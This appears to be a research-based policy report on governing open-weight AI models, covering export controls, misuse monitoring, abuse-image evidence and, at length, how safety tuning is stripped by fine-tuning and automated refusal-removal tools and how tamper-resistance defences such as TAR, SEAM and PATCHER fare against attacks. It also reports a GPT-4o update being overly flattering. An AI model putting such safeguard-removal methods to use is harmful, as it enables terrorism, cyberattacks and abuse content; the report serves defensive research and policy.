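The federal government has recently acted before release. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 became the first leading American model that a government review cleared for release, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026). At this stage, an order can still prevent copies of open weights from existing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Mozilla reported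 in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

An American order against publishing weights could also be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. This is less of a problem for a recall of a hosted model, because the developer is providing a service and hasn't published the weights.

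### What an order to intermediaries can do

Most people get open-weight models through a company, and a government can give orders to companies. Three kinds matter here.

Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model and block new uploads of the same file, but the earlier withdrawals suggest that this mostly deters casual users.

A recall order is more effective when companies run the model for others. A host can replace a faulty version with a corrected one for all its customers at once, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or stop offering the model. This works especially well for models as large as Kimi K3, which few attackers can run themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but describes the firms that provide access as "often best positioned" to deal with misuse and security threats. A small model that runs on a laptop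 needs no host, so its users can ignore the order.

A cloud provider's customers can load any model onto the machines they rent. The provider knows who is paying and how many chips they use but may not know which weights are in memory. To enforce an order against one model, it would have to inspect its customers' work, including that of hospitals and law firms that chose to run their own copy for privacy. SB 1047's blunter approach would have required operators to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. This would require no inspection, but it would apply only to very large customers.

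In the United States, the debate about intermediaries is mostly about Chinese models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) discusses reported government plans to make companies liable for hosting these models, and an industry letter opposing restrictions. Another option is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods or technology. Because the list restricts what Americans send, adding the Chinese developer Moonshot wouldn't by itself forbid anyone to download its weights, though it might frighten some hosts into dropping them. Liability for hosting would be more direct, but the burden would fall first on American businesses that use the models lawfully. Their competitors abroad, and criminals, could use a host in another country.

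### What export controls can and cannot do

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending something abroad. It can also cover a "deemed export", the release of technology to a foreign national inside the country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used this power against two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A discussion on ChinaTalk explained that the department did so in a private letter to the company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

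In effect, a single letter had recalled two of the world's leading models. Whether the letter controlled an export is debatable, since foreign users received answers while the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government got the extra safeguards, so the letter wasn't a complete failure. The government could press Anthropic only because the company still controlled the models.

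The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, as Lawfare noted. A letter to Z.ai would have had little force, and a letter to an American developer would be just as useless once its weights were public. American export rules reflect this. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption because it leaves most open-source development outside the controls. The export-control specialist Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the Trump administration isn't enforcing them.

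Closing the exemption would require developers to get a licence before publishing. Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Such a rule would have these effects on access, but that isn't a decisive objection if a particular model is dangerous enough. The objection about domestic misuse holds however dangerous the model is, because an export rule isn't designed to stop an American criminal from using an American model.

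Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, US rules treated strong encryption as a munition, but the encryption program PGP still spread around the world. Volunteers exported one version legally by printing its source code in books and scanning the pages in Europe.

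Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, because they are physical goods and large models need many of them. Restricting chips can slow the training of new models and make a released model more expensive to run, but it can't remove a copy of the weights from someone who already has the hardware.

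China's government is best placed to stop the release of leading open-weight models, since most of their developers are in China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) finds that the government hasn't settled on a policy. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

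## Monitoring after release

Somebody has to notice a fault before a developer can patch it or a government can order a recall. The developer of a hosted model can look for problems itself. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how detection tools, staff and outside partners flag suspicious activity on Claude. Investigators then examine it to learn what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. Anthropic bans the accounts, adjusts its filters to catch similar misuse, and shares what it has learned with governments and other companies.

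Monitoring therefore lets a developer stop a particular user, and it also shows the developer which safeguards failed.

### An espionage group that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, at least two of whom were undergraduates. They set up Claude to search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. Claude took a product's software apart, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code on a copy of the product in the group's lab, repeating these steps until an attack worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

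The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company, and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. By then the group had already stolen the data, so monitoring ended the operation early but didn't prevent the theft.

Anthropic could describe the group's methods in this detail because the work had passed through its servers. It can also look for patterns across cases. When it examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, it found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. A developer that knows this can aim its filters at those stages.

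Account bans work less well against people using someone else's account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to the service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, hiding the activity among the real owners' traffic. Anthropic can't count misuse it failed to detect, and if a banned user switches to a downloaded model, it can no longer monitor them.

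### What the developer of an open-weight model doesn't learn

If the Changsha group had run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Z.ai could not have stopped it and would probably never have known. Z.ai staff acknowledge this in a risk framework they wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that developers who release weights can't monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source.

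The missing information also matters for the next model. Because OpenAI could monitor usage and read feedback, it learned within days that its GPT-4o update was too flattering. A developer that had only published weights might train a successor with the same fault before learning of it.

The developer would hear about some faults, because honest users complain when a model gets in their way. A criminal whose attack succeeded has no reason to tell the developer that the refusals didn't work. The feedback may therefore push the developer towards fewer refusals, even if the existing ones are too weak.

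Companies that host open-weight models may notice misuse, but this helps the developer only if the companies share what they find. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes such information sharing as immature.

### Five partial substitutes

A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that people don't notice but software can detect. In one common scheme for text, the program running the model uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each token, then makes the model more likely to choose a token from one half. In 200 tokens of text without a watermark, about 100 would come from the favoured half. If 140 do, the text almost certainly carries the watermark, since chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in ten million passages.

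A watermark can show that a particular model probably produced a text or image, but not who used the model. Casper and colleagues point out that users can disable watermarking schemes that depend on the software used to run the model. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights less precisely to save memory, can make it undetectable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can also forge watermarks, so finding one doesn't prove that the model produced the output. If a copy holder never publishes the output, nobody else can test it for a watermark.

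A fingerprint identifies the model itself. The developer might train the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, or add a faint pattern of noise to its weights. If Moonshot suspected that a company was secretly selling access to a Kimi model, it could type the phrase into the company's service and look for the odd reply. It would need the weights file to check for the noise pattern. Fingerprints help enforce licences, although distillation or several alterations combined may remove them. They don't show what people ask the model to do, and a developer can't test a copy on a private computer that it can't query or inspect.

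Researchers can also trace a model's ancestry without any planted mark. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative stays closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. Statistical tests can use this similarity to tell whether two models are related. On a site like Hugging Face, such tests could show which models people adapt most and whether an uploader has hidden a model's origin.

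Comparing two models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the family tree of a whole site would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models added each day. Current methods also struggle with models merged from several parents. They cover only published models, so they would miss one that someone fine-tunes for fraud and keeps on a laptop.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open weights treat misuse of hosted models as indirect evidence of how people may be misusing downloaded copies. After reading about the Changsha group, for example, Z.ai could reasonably assume that someone might build the same attack system around GLM. Such evidence can reveal a type of misuse but not how common it is, because people who fear detection have a reason to avoid hosted models. Abuse could therefore be much less common on Claude than among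 people running private copies, or at least quite different in kind.

Lastly, developers can learn from incident reports. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT all keep public records of harm involving AI. Unlike the technical methods, these records can reveal harm from a private copy if a victim, journalist or police officer notices it. But NIST reports that each database uses its own criteria and that, according to experts, the databases depend heavily on news coverage. A fraud victim also usually can't tell that a model wrote the message, let alone which one.

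Developers of open-weight models have said little about any methods they use to trace their models' spread. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports for widely used models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of tracing tools. Some developers may use such tools without reporting them.

### How abuse images come to light

The best evidence of harm from downloaded models comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that examined images from a dark-web forum in 2023. Its analysts, who have legal permission to view child sexual abuse material, search for it online and take reports from the public. They therefore find the harm through the images rather than by monitoring the models.

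The IWF counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025, going by the totals on the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page. The charity then found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

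IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate such material, though not all of it came from open models. Many offenders add a LoRA, a small file that changes a model's output without replacing its original weights. An ordinary home computer can train one. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some that offenders had trained to reproduce the likenesses of known victims.

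The analysts can connect an image to a model through forums where offenders discuss their methods, or through the image file, which sometimes names the model, software and LoRA used. Offenders can remove that information from the file. In some cases, analysts know an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened.

Offenders on some forums also warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider could keep records and trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. This is direct evidence that monitoring deters some people from misusing hosted models, but these offenders use local models instead.

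These figures don't measure the total amount of abuse. The IWF says its counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. New open-source video models may have contributed to the rise in videos, but the charity doesn't record this systematically. It also can't see models on offline computers or files that offenders exchange through encrypted networks, so it expects there are many more abusive models than it can find.

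Victims' reports are another source of evidence. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and Childline, lets children in the UK report sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cites 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which children believed that someone had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, and the figures don't show how many came from open-weight models. The figures also leave out images that children don't know exist.

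### Why few reported incidents are weak evidence

AI-generated child abuse images are unusually easy to detect because they circulate, they are illegal, and specialists search for them. Most other misuse of AI leaves less evidence. Malware, for example, may look the same whether a person, Claude or a downloaded model wrote it.

The public learns of an open-weight model's misuse only if somebody notices the harm, realises that AI was involved, identifies the model and publishes the finding. If these steps happened 50%, 10%, 10% and 20% of the time, only one case in 1,000 would become public. If each of *N* independent cases has a chance *q* of becoming public, the chance that none does is (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

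| Chance that a case becomes public | No reports if there are 10 cases | No reports if there are 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% |

In the top row, an absence of reports is less than three times as likely with 10 cases of misuse as with 1,000, so it barely helps to distinguish the two. In the bottom row, it is about 20,000 times as likely, so it would be good evidence that misuse is rare. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how thorough the search is. Even with a weak search, an absence of reports isn't evidence of widespread hidden misuse, because it is still somewhat more likely when there are fewer cases.

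The strength of the evidence also depends on how noticeable the harm is. People would notice an attack that shut down a country's hospitals even if they never identified the model behind it, so the absence of such attacks is stronger evidence than the absence of reports about small frauds. It is weaker evidence about models released last month, because attackers have had little time to use them.

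For the same reason, comparing Anthropic's 832 banned accounts with a handful of public reports about an open-weight model doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous. Of the two developers, only Anthropic has records to search.

Better evidence would come from looking for cases instead of waiting for someone to report them. Police could record which models they find on the computers they seize. That sample would cover only people they had caught, but it would include private copies. Researchers could also survey offenders anonymously. Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, got 5,171 responses to a survey about viewing abuse material, and a similar survey could ask which models people use.

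Two independent searches could help estimate the total number of abusive models, including those both missed. If one team found 200, another found 150, and 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000. This assumes that every model is equally easy to find. Models that never leave a private computer cannot appear on either list, so the real total would be higher.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has proposed that the federal government collect evidence on open-weight models, including the capability gap between open and proprietary models, and compare it with specified thresholds for action. Capability tests don't depend on victims reporting attacks. Lee's experiment with GLM 5.3 and Firefox, for example, showed what an attacker could do. However, these tests can't measure how many people are carrying out such attacks.

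### The case for leaving users unwatched

A lawyer preparing a defence or a journalist protecting a source may have good reason to keep their work off a company's servers. Monitoring can expose them even if the company means well. NIST lists threats to privacy and security among the barriers to monitoring, and cites research on how the times and details of an AI agent's activity could identify its user even without a name. A company can reduce this risk by studying only summaries of many conversations, but it then sees less of what each user does.

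The log itself may endanger a dissident, because a hostile government might order the company to hand it over, or might steal it. A model on an offline laptop creates no record on anyone else's servers, though the police could still seize the laptop. Tse and colleagues count private and offline use among the main benefits of open weights, so these users want open weights partly because the developer cannot monitor them.

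But governments can have the same privacy. Anthropic found people using Claude to build surveillance systems for identifying and tracking dissidents, and disrupted that work. The company could not have seen a security service doing the same thing with a downloaded model.

Some users who need confidentiality don't need a public release. A hospital, for example, can identify itself to a developer and sign a contract for a private copy of the weights. But a dissident may not be able to apply safely, because the application would create a record that a hostile government could find.

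## Safety tuning and how easily it is removed

A developer that can't watch or patch downloaded copies has to rely on safeguards inside the weights. In most open-weight models, the main safeguard is safety tuning. In 2023, researchers removed it from a large model for less than $200. By 2026, a newspaper could do the same in under ten minutes with a free tool.

### Why the ability stays in the weights

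A model can have the skills for a task and still refuse it. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, draws this distinction in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from the US Military Academy at West Point. He argues that a model with a chemist's skills will also have knowledge of explosives, because the same competence is both useful and dangerous. Safety tuning leaves most of that competence intact and changes which requests the model refuses.

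Hadley's team gave a range of models the same requests and varied only the stated reason. The models complied 17% of the time when the prompt declared a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when it claimed the request was for research, although they were equally capable of answering in both cases.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of a model. Stokel-Walker describes 2024 research in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that one small piece of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. Without that piece, models were much more likely to answer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) similarly point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers often use fine-tuning to remove refusals, not to teach the model anything harmful.

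This is why removal costs so little. The attacker only has to break one habit.

Users can weaken safety tuning by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data, and the models then gave more harmful answers while losing almost no general ability. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts may therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests without ever noticing.

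### From ten examples to an automated tool

In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safety behaviour from a hosted commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars, through a service the model's developer sold. Later that month, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, whose weights were public. With one graphics card and less than $200, they cut its refusal rate to roughly 1%, according to CTC Sentinel.

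Those models were weak by today's standards, and Llama 2 without its safety tuning would not have helped a capable attacker much. But the method also worked on better models. Researchers have now removed the safety tuning from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, although Hadley says removal gets harder as models grow.

Until late 2025, removing safety tuning still took some expertise. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates it. In May 2026, the Financial Times used the tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The newspaper and the AI safety company Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. It answered a question about spreading chlorine gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse, according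 to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

These tests show that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers would help anyone. For example, the altered Llama answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, which toxicology references already give. The stories about children are different because the text itself is the harm, whether or not it is accurate.

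Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them, and that Gemma 4 had lost its safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the technique is a "known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before launch.

### How models answer with and without refusals

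Hadley's figures come from a pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models in the summer of 2026. Four of the models were closed and 23 had open weights. Each prompt asked for help with some form of terrorism, and the testers asked only once, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the team's list.

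The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what a web search would find. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of requests about topics such as operational security and planning.

Two of the 27 models were public derivatives whose makers had removed the safety tuning, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, but Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic got a similar result when it tested GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed.

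Removing safety tuning therefore takes away a safeguard that was already unreliable. The safeguard still has some value, and some developers' tuning works much better than others'. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, so an open-weight developer can evidently tune a model about as well as a closed one can.

Compliance with harmful requests is also a poor measure of danger on its own. Hadley notes that models stripped of safety tuning can perform measurably worse than the originals, and an attacker gains nothing from answers that are confident but wrong.

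### Counting the altered models

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has made. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety tuning. It found 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that other users had made to run on ordinary computers.

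Weidmann's tool greatly sped up the publication of models with their safety tuning removed. People published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts making such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with new arrivals rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) covered only one removal technique and reported more than 6,000 models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. All the counts show steep growth, but they can't be added together or treated as exact. 10a Labs, for example,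 used an AI model to sort its search results and didn't have people check the accuracy of the sorting.

The totals are also a poor measure of how many people misuse these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one of them. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or malware. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group.

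New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, some months before the automated tool appeared. The growth coincided with the spread of software that lets people install a compressed model with one command. To make a stripped model available to the public, somebody therefore has to package it in compressed form as well as remove its refusals. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face with all 936 of its copies, but other copies survive elsewhere.

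### Training a model to withstand tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. The most influential idea is to attack the model during training, measure the effect, and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves less. The aim is a model that performs well on ordinary tasks and still performs poorly on harmful ones after someone has tampered with its weights.

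Write *w* for the weights the developer will release, and *a*(*w*) for what they become after an attack *a*. The developer looks for the *w* that minimises

λ · average of *H*(*a*(*w*)) + *R*(*w*)

*H* is a penalty that grows as the attacked model gets better at harmful tasks, averaged over a collection *A* of simulated attacks. *R* is a penalty for losing ordinary ability, and λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance to tampering. Without *R*, random weights would be a solution, because they resist tampering perfectly even though they are useless.

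Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put this into practice with a method called TAR. To block hazardous knowledge, it works roughly as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard to the model.
2. Run a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps on a copy.
3. Measure how well the attacked copy does on harmful material.
4. Shift the original weights in a direction that should make the attacked copy do worse, while holding ordinary performance steady.
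5. Repeat 750 times with different attacks.

Step 4 is hard to compute exactly because a change to the original weights alters every later step of the attack. TAR approximates it by calculating the helpful direction at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones.

The choice of *H* mattered a lot. TAR did better when *H* rewarded the attacked model for spreading its guesses evenly over the possible next tokens, which hindered the attacker throughout the attack. When *H* rewarded a large training error for the attacker, the more obvious choice, the model learned to produce an enormous error for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered.

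Tamirisa and colleagues tried the method on the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, then tested the resulting model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Subject blocked | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR | Hazardous questions after attacks, undefended | Hazardous questions after attacks, TAR |
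|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 28.6% |

After being attacked, a model protected with TAR still did little better than guessing on chemistry and cybersecurity questions, whereas earlier safeguards had mostly failed under the same attacks. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points, a large sacrifice for a developer whose competitors aren't making it.

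TAR did much less for refusals than for blocking knowledge, which accounted for the strong results in the table. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. The paper reported that some kinds of fine-tuning overcame TAR more easily than others, and suggested that future work could fix these weaknesses.

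### What happened when other people attacked the defences

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the ten-example experiment, later studied these newer defences. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released in December 2024, works through several case studies and warns against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. Later work has mostly supported this warning. Kuo and colleagues say that even trivial changes to the fine-tuning can defeat safeguards designed to survive resource-intensive attacks.

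Designers have tended to test their own defences. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

TamperBench is an attempt to test all models in the same way. It ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, including five with added defences. For each pairing of attack and model, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A grader scored the answers from 0, for no useful help with a harmful request, to 1, for full and convincing help.

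Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Among the five defended models, TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its general ability score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that gap came from the model failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

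The team then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four hardly changed the average score under malicious attack. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that they could barely answer ordinary questions, and attackers could still get harmful answers from them. TAR, the seventh, lowered one model's average score from 0.85 to 0.79 and didn't help the other two.

Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After harmful fine-tuning, the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 and the version with 8 billion scored 0.83, where a higher score is worse.

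Some of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. In the one encouraging result, a carefully adjusted defence called Booster cut the score on one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 against this weaker attack. Against the full-strength attack, no setting brought any model below 0.82.

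TamperBench mostly concerns fine-tuning, but an attacker does not have to fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. They used two attacks that need few resources and no fine-tuning, so the attacks did not trigger this damage. On one set of test prompts, the more effective attack raised the share of harmful answers from 13% to 85% for ordinary Llama 3.1, from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

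Those figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because they count a prompt as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate was 58% against SEAM and only 6% against TAR. TAR held up worse on a different set of prompts, where the full attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run their own copy have options that require fewer resources.

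Defences have also continued to improve. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which trains models against much longer simulated attacks. It runs an attack of a few hundred steps, records the total change in the weights as δ, and trains the model to behave safely with both weights *w* and weights *w* + δ. Reusing each δ for many training steps keeps the computation manageable.

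On a small Qwen model, the defence PATCHER cut the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning to 18%, compared with 56% for ordinary safety tuning and 91% for TAR, another defence. PATCHER helped much less when the attack used harmful examples from an unfamiliar source, with a rate of 71% compared with 76% for ordinary safety tuning. It also became less effective as the attacker's dataset grew. TamperBench did not test PATCHER, so the favourable results still come only from its designers.

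In most of these studies, a defence does well against attacks that resemble the ones it trained on and much worse against others. The developer chooses the collection *A* in the formula above, but the attacker can choose something outside it. Hossain and colleagues note that their results concern refusals, and that models which never learned the harmful material may behave differently.

### A fixed safeguard and improving attacks

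A developer has to choose *A* before release, based on the attacks known at the time. After that, the safeguard in every downloaded copy stays the same, while researchers and criminals keep looking for ways around it.

An attacker who wants to remove a particular safeguard will use the cheapest method known at the time, so that method sets the cost of removal. New discoveries can lower this cost or leave it unchanged, possibly for years, but it can't rise unless people forget a method. It will also tend to fall as computing gets cheaper.

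If a hosted model becomes easy to attack, the developer can make it harder again by retraining the model or adding a filter that blocks the easiest method. Attackers can look for new jailbreaks and the developer can keep patching them, indefinitely. The developer cannot patch a copy that someone has already downloaded, so an attacker can keep trying new methods on it without the developer being able to respond.

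SEAM, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, was published in 2025. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues bypassed it without fine-tuning. They also proposed adding the new attack to the training, which reduces the attack's success rate by 10 to 20%. A developer could do this for its next model, but it would not help SEAM-protected copies that people had already downloaded.

An attacker also needs only one method that works, so a defender has to anticipate all of them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. A good test result at release is therefore an upper limit on how well a safeguard will hold. Developers should probably assume that the refusals will be removed at some point and ask what the model could do without them. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release for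 which the developer has published a test of whether the model's refusals withstand removal, though OpenAI did study a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss before releasing the original model.

### What a higher cost can still achieve

A safeguard that attackers can eventually remove can still stop most people from misusing a model. Someone who is angry for an evening, for example, won't spend a month on machine learning to remove it. Even Qi, Wei and colleagues, who are sceptical of present methods, see promise in safeguards that take an attacker more effort and resources to remove.

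The comparison is flawed because a burglar has to pick each lock separately, whereas once one person has removed a model's refusals, everyone else can download the result. Suppose a better defence raised the cost of removal from $200 to $20,000. Lin, Li and colleagues found that uncensored models on Hugging Face averaged 15,461 downloads each, which would put the cost at about $1.30 per download. A few very popular models raise the average a lot, and the number of downloads isn't the number of users, but the cost per user would still be small. The higher cost of removal would protect the public only if it deterred everybody who might share the result, including hobbyists who do this for fun and companies that sell access to uncensored models.

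Making safety tuning harder to remove is more useful in some other situations, most clearly against accidental damage. The law firm that fine-tunes on contracts isn't searching for a weakness, so the argument about improving attacks doesn't apply to it. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL did nothing against malicious attacks, but it reduced harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. This is a modest gain for users who want the safeguard to work.

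Delaying the removal of safeguards also helps. If Gemma 4's safeguards had lasted two months instead of 90 minutes, people defending against its misuse would have had two months to prepare. The extra time would help most against cyberattacks, since software makers can patch vulnerable software quickly.

Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. When Hossain and colleagues ran an attack aimed at getting harmful answers without regard to general ability, one Qwen model's score for general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. The resulting model would comply with almost any request but handle most of them badly. If a defence could force this trade-off on every attacker, attackers could still remove the refusals easily but would gain little from it. SEAM aims to do this but so far works only against attackers who fine-tune. Hadley considers building refusals that nobody can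 remove without destroying the model's capability one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety.

Preventing the removal of safety tuning would also disadvantage lawful users. According to Michigan Public, Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, says that models without refusals help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre says that police may use them to simulate attacks. Weidmann objects more broadly that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else's models may discuss, and fears that only the powerful will have unrestricted ones.

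That objection is strong against refusals that cover fiction, politics or ordinary security work, but much weaker against a safeguard that covers only the making of biological weapons, which hardly any lawful user needs help with. Developers who want permanent safeguards will find them easier to justify, and may lose less of the model's general ability, if they keep them that narrow.

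## Unlearning and filtering before release

Since people can strip a model's refusals cheaply, a developer may prefer to publish a model without dangerous knowledge or abilities. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Data filtering instead removes the material before training. Filtering has so far held up much better against people who alter the weights, but it doesn't work for every kind of ability.

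### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset *D* and now wants to remove part of it, *F*. The cleanest solution is to train again from the beginning on everything except *F*. Unlearning is exact if its result matches that retrained model. Training involves chance, so two runs never produce identical weights. The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) therefore compares probabilities:

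P(*U*(*D*, *F*, *A*(*D*))) = P(*A*(*D* without *F*))

*A* is the training procedure and *U* is the unlearning procedure. Under the equation, unlearning must produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining would.

Retraining a large model takes about as much compute as training it did. SISA reduces this by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each, so that deleting a document requires retraining only one of them. With 20 shards, a single deletion takes 5% of the compute of a full retraining. But 50 deletions scattered at random would affect about 92% of the shards (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), eliminating most of the saving.

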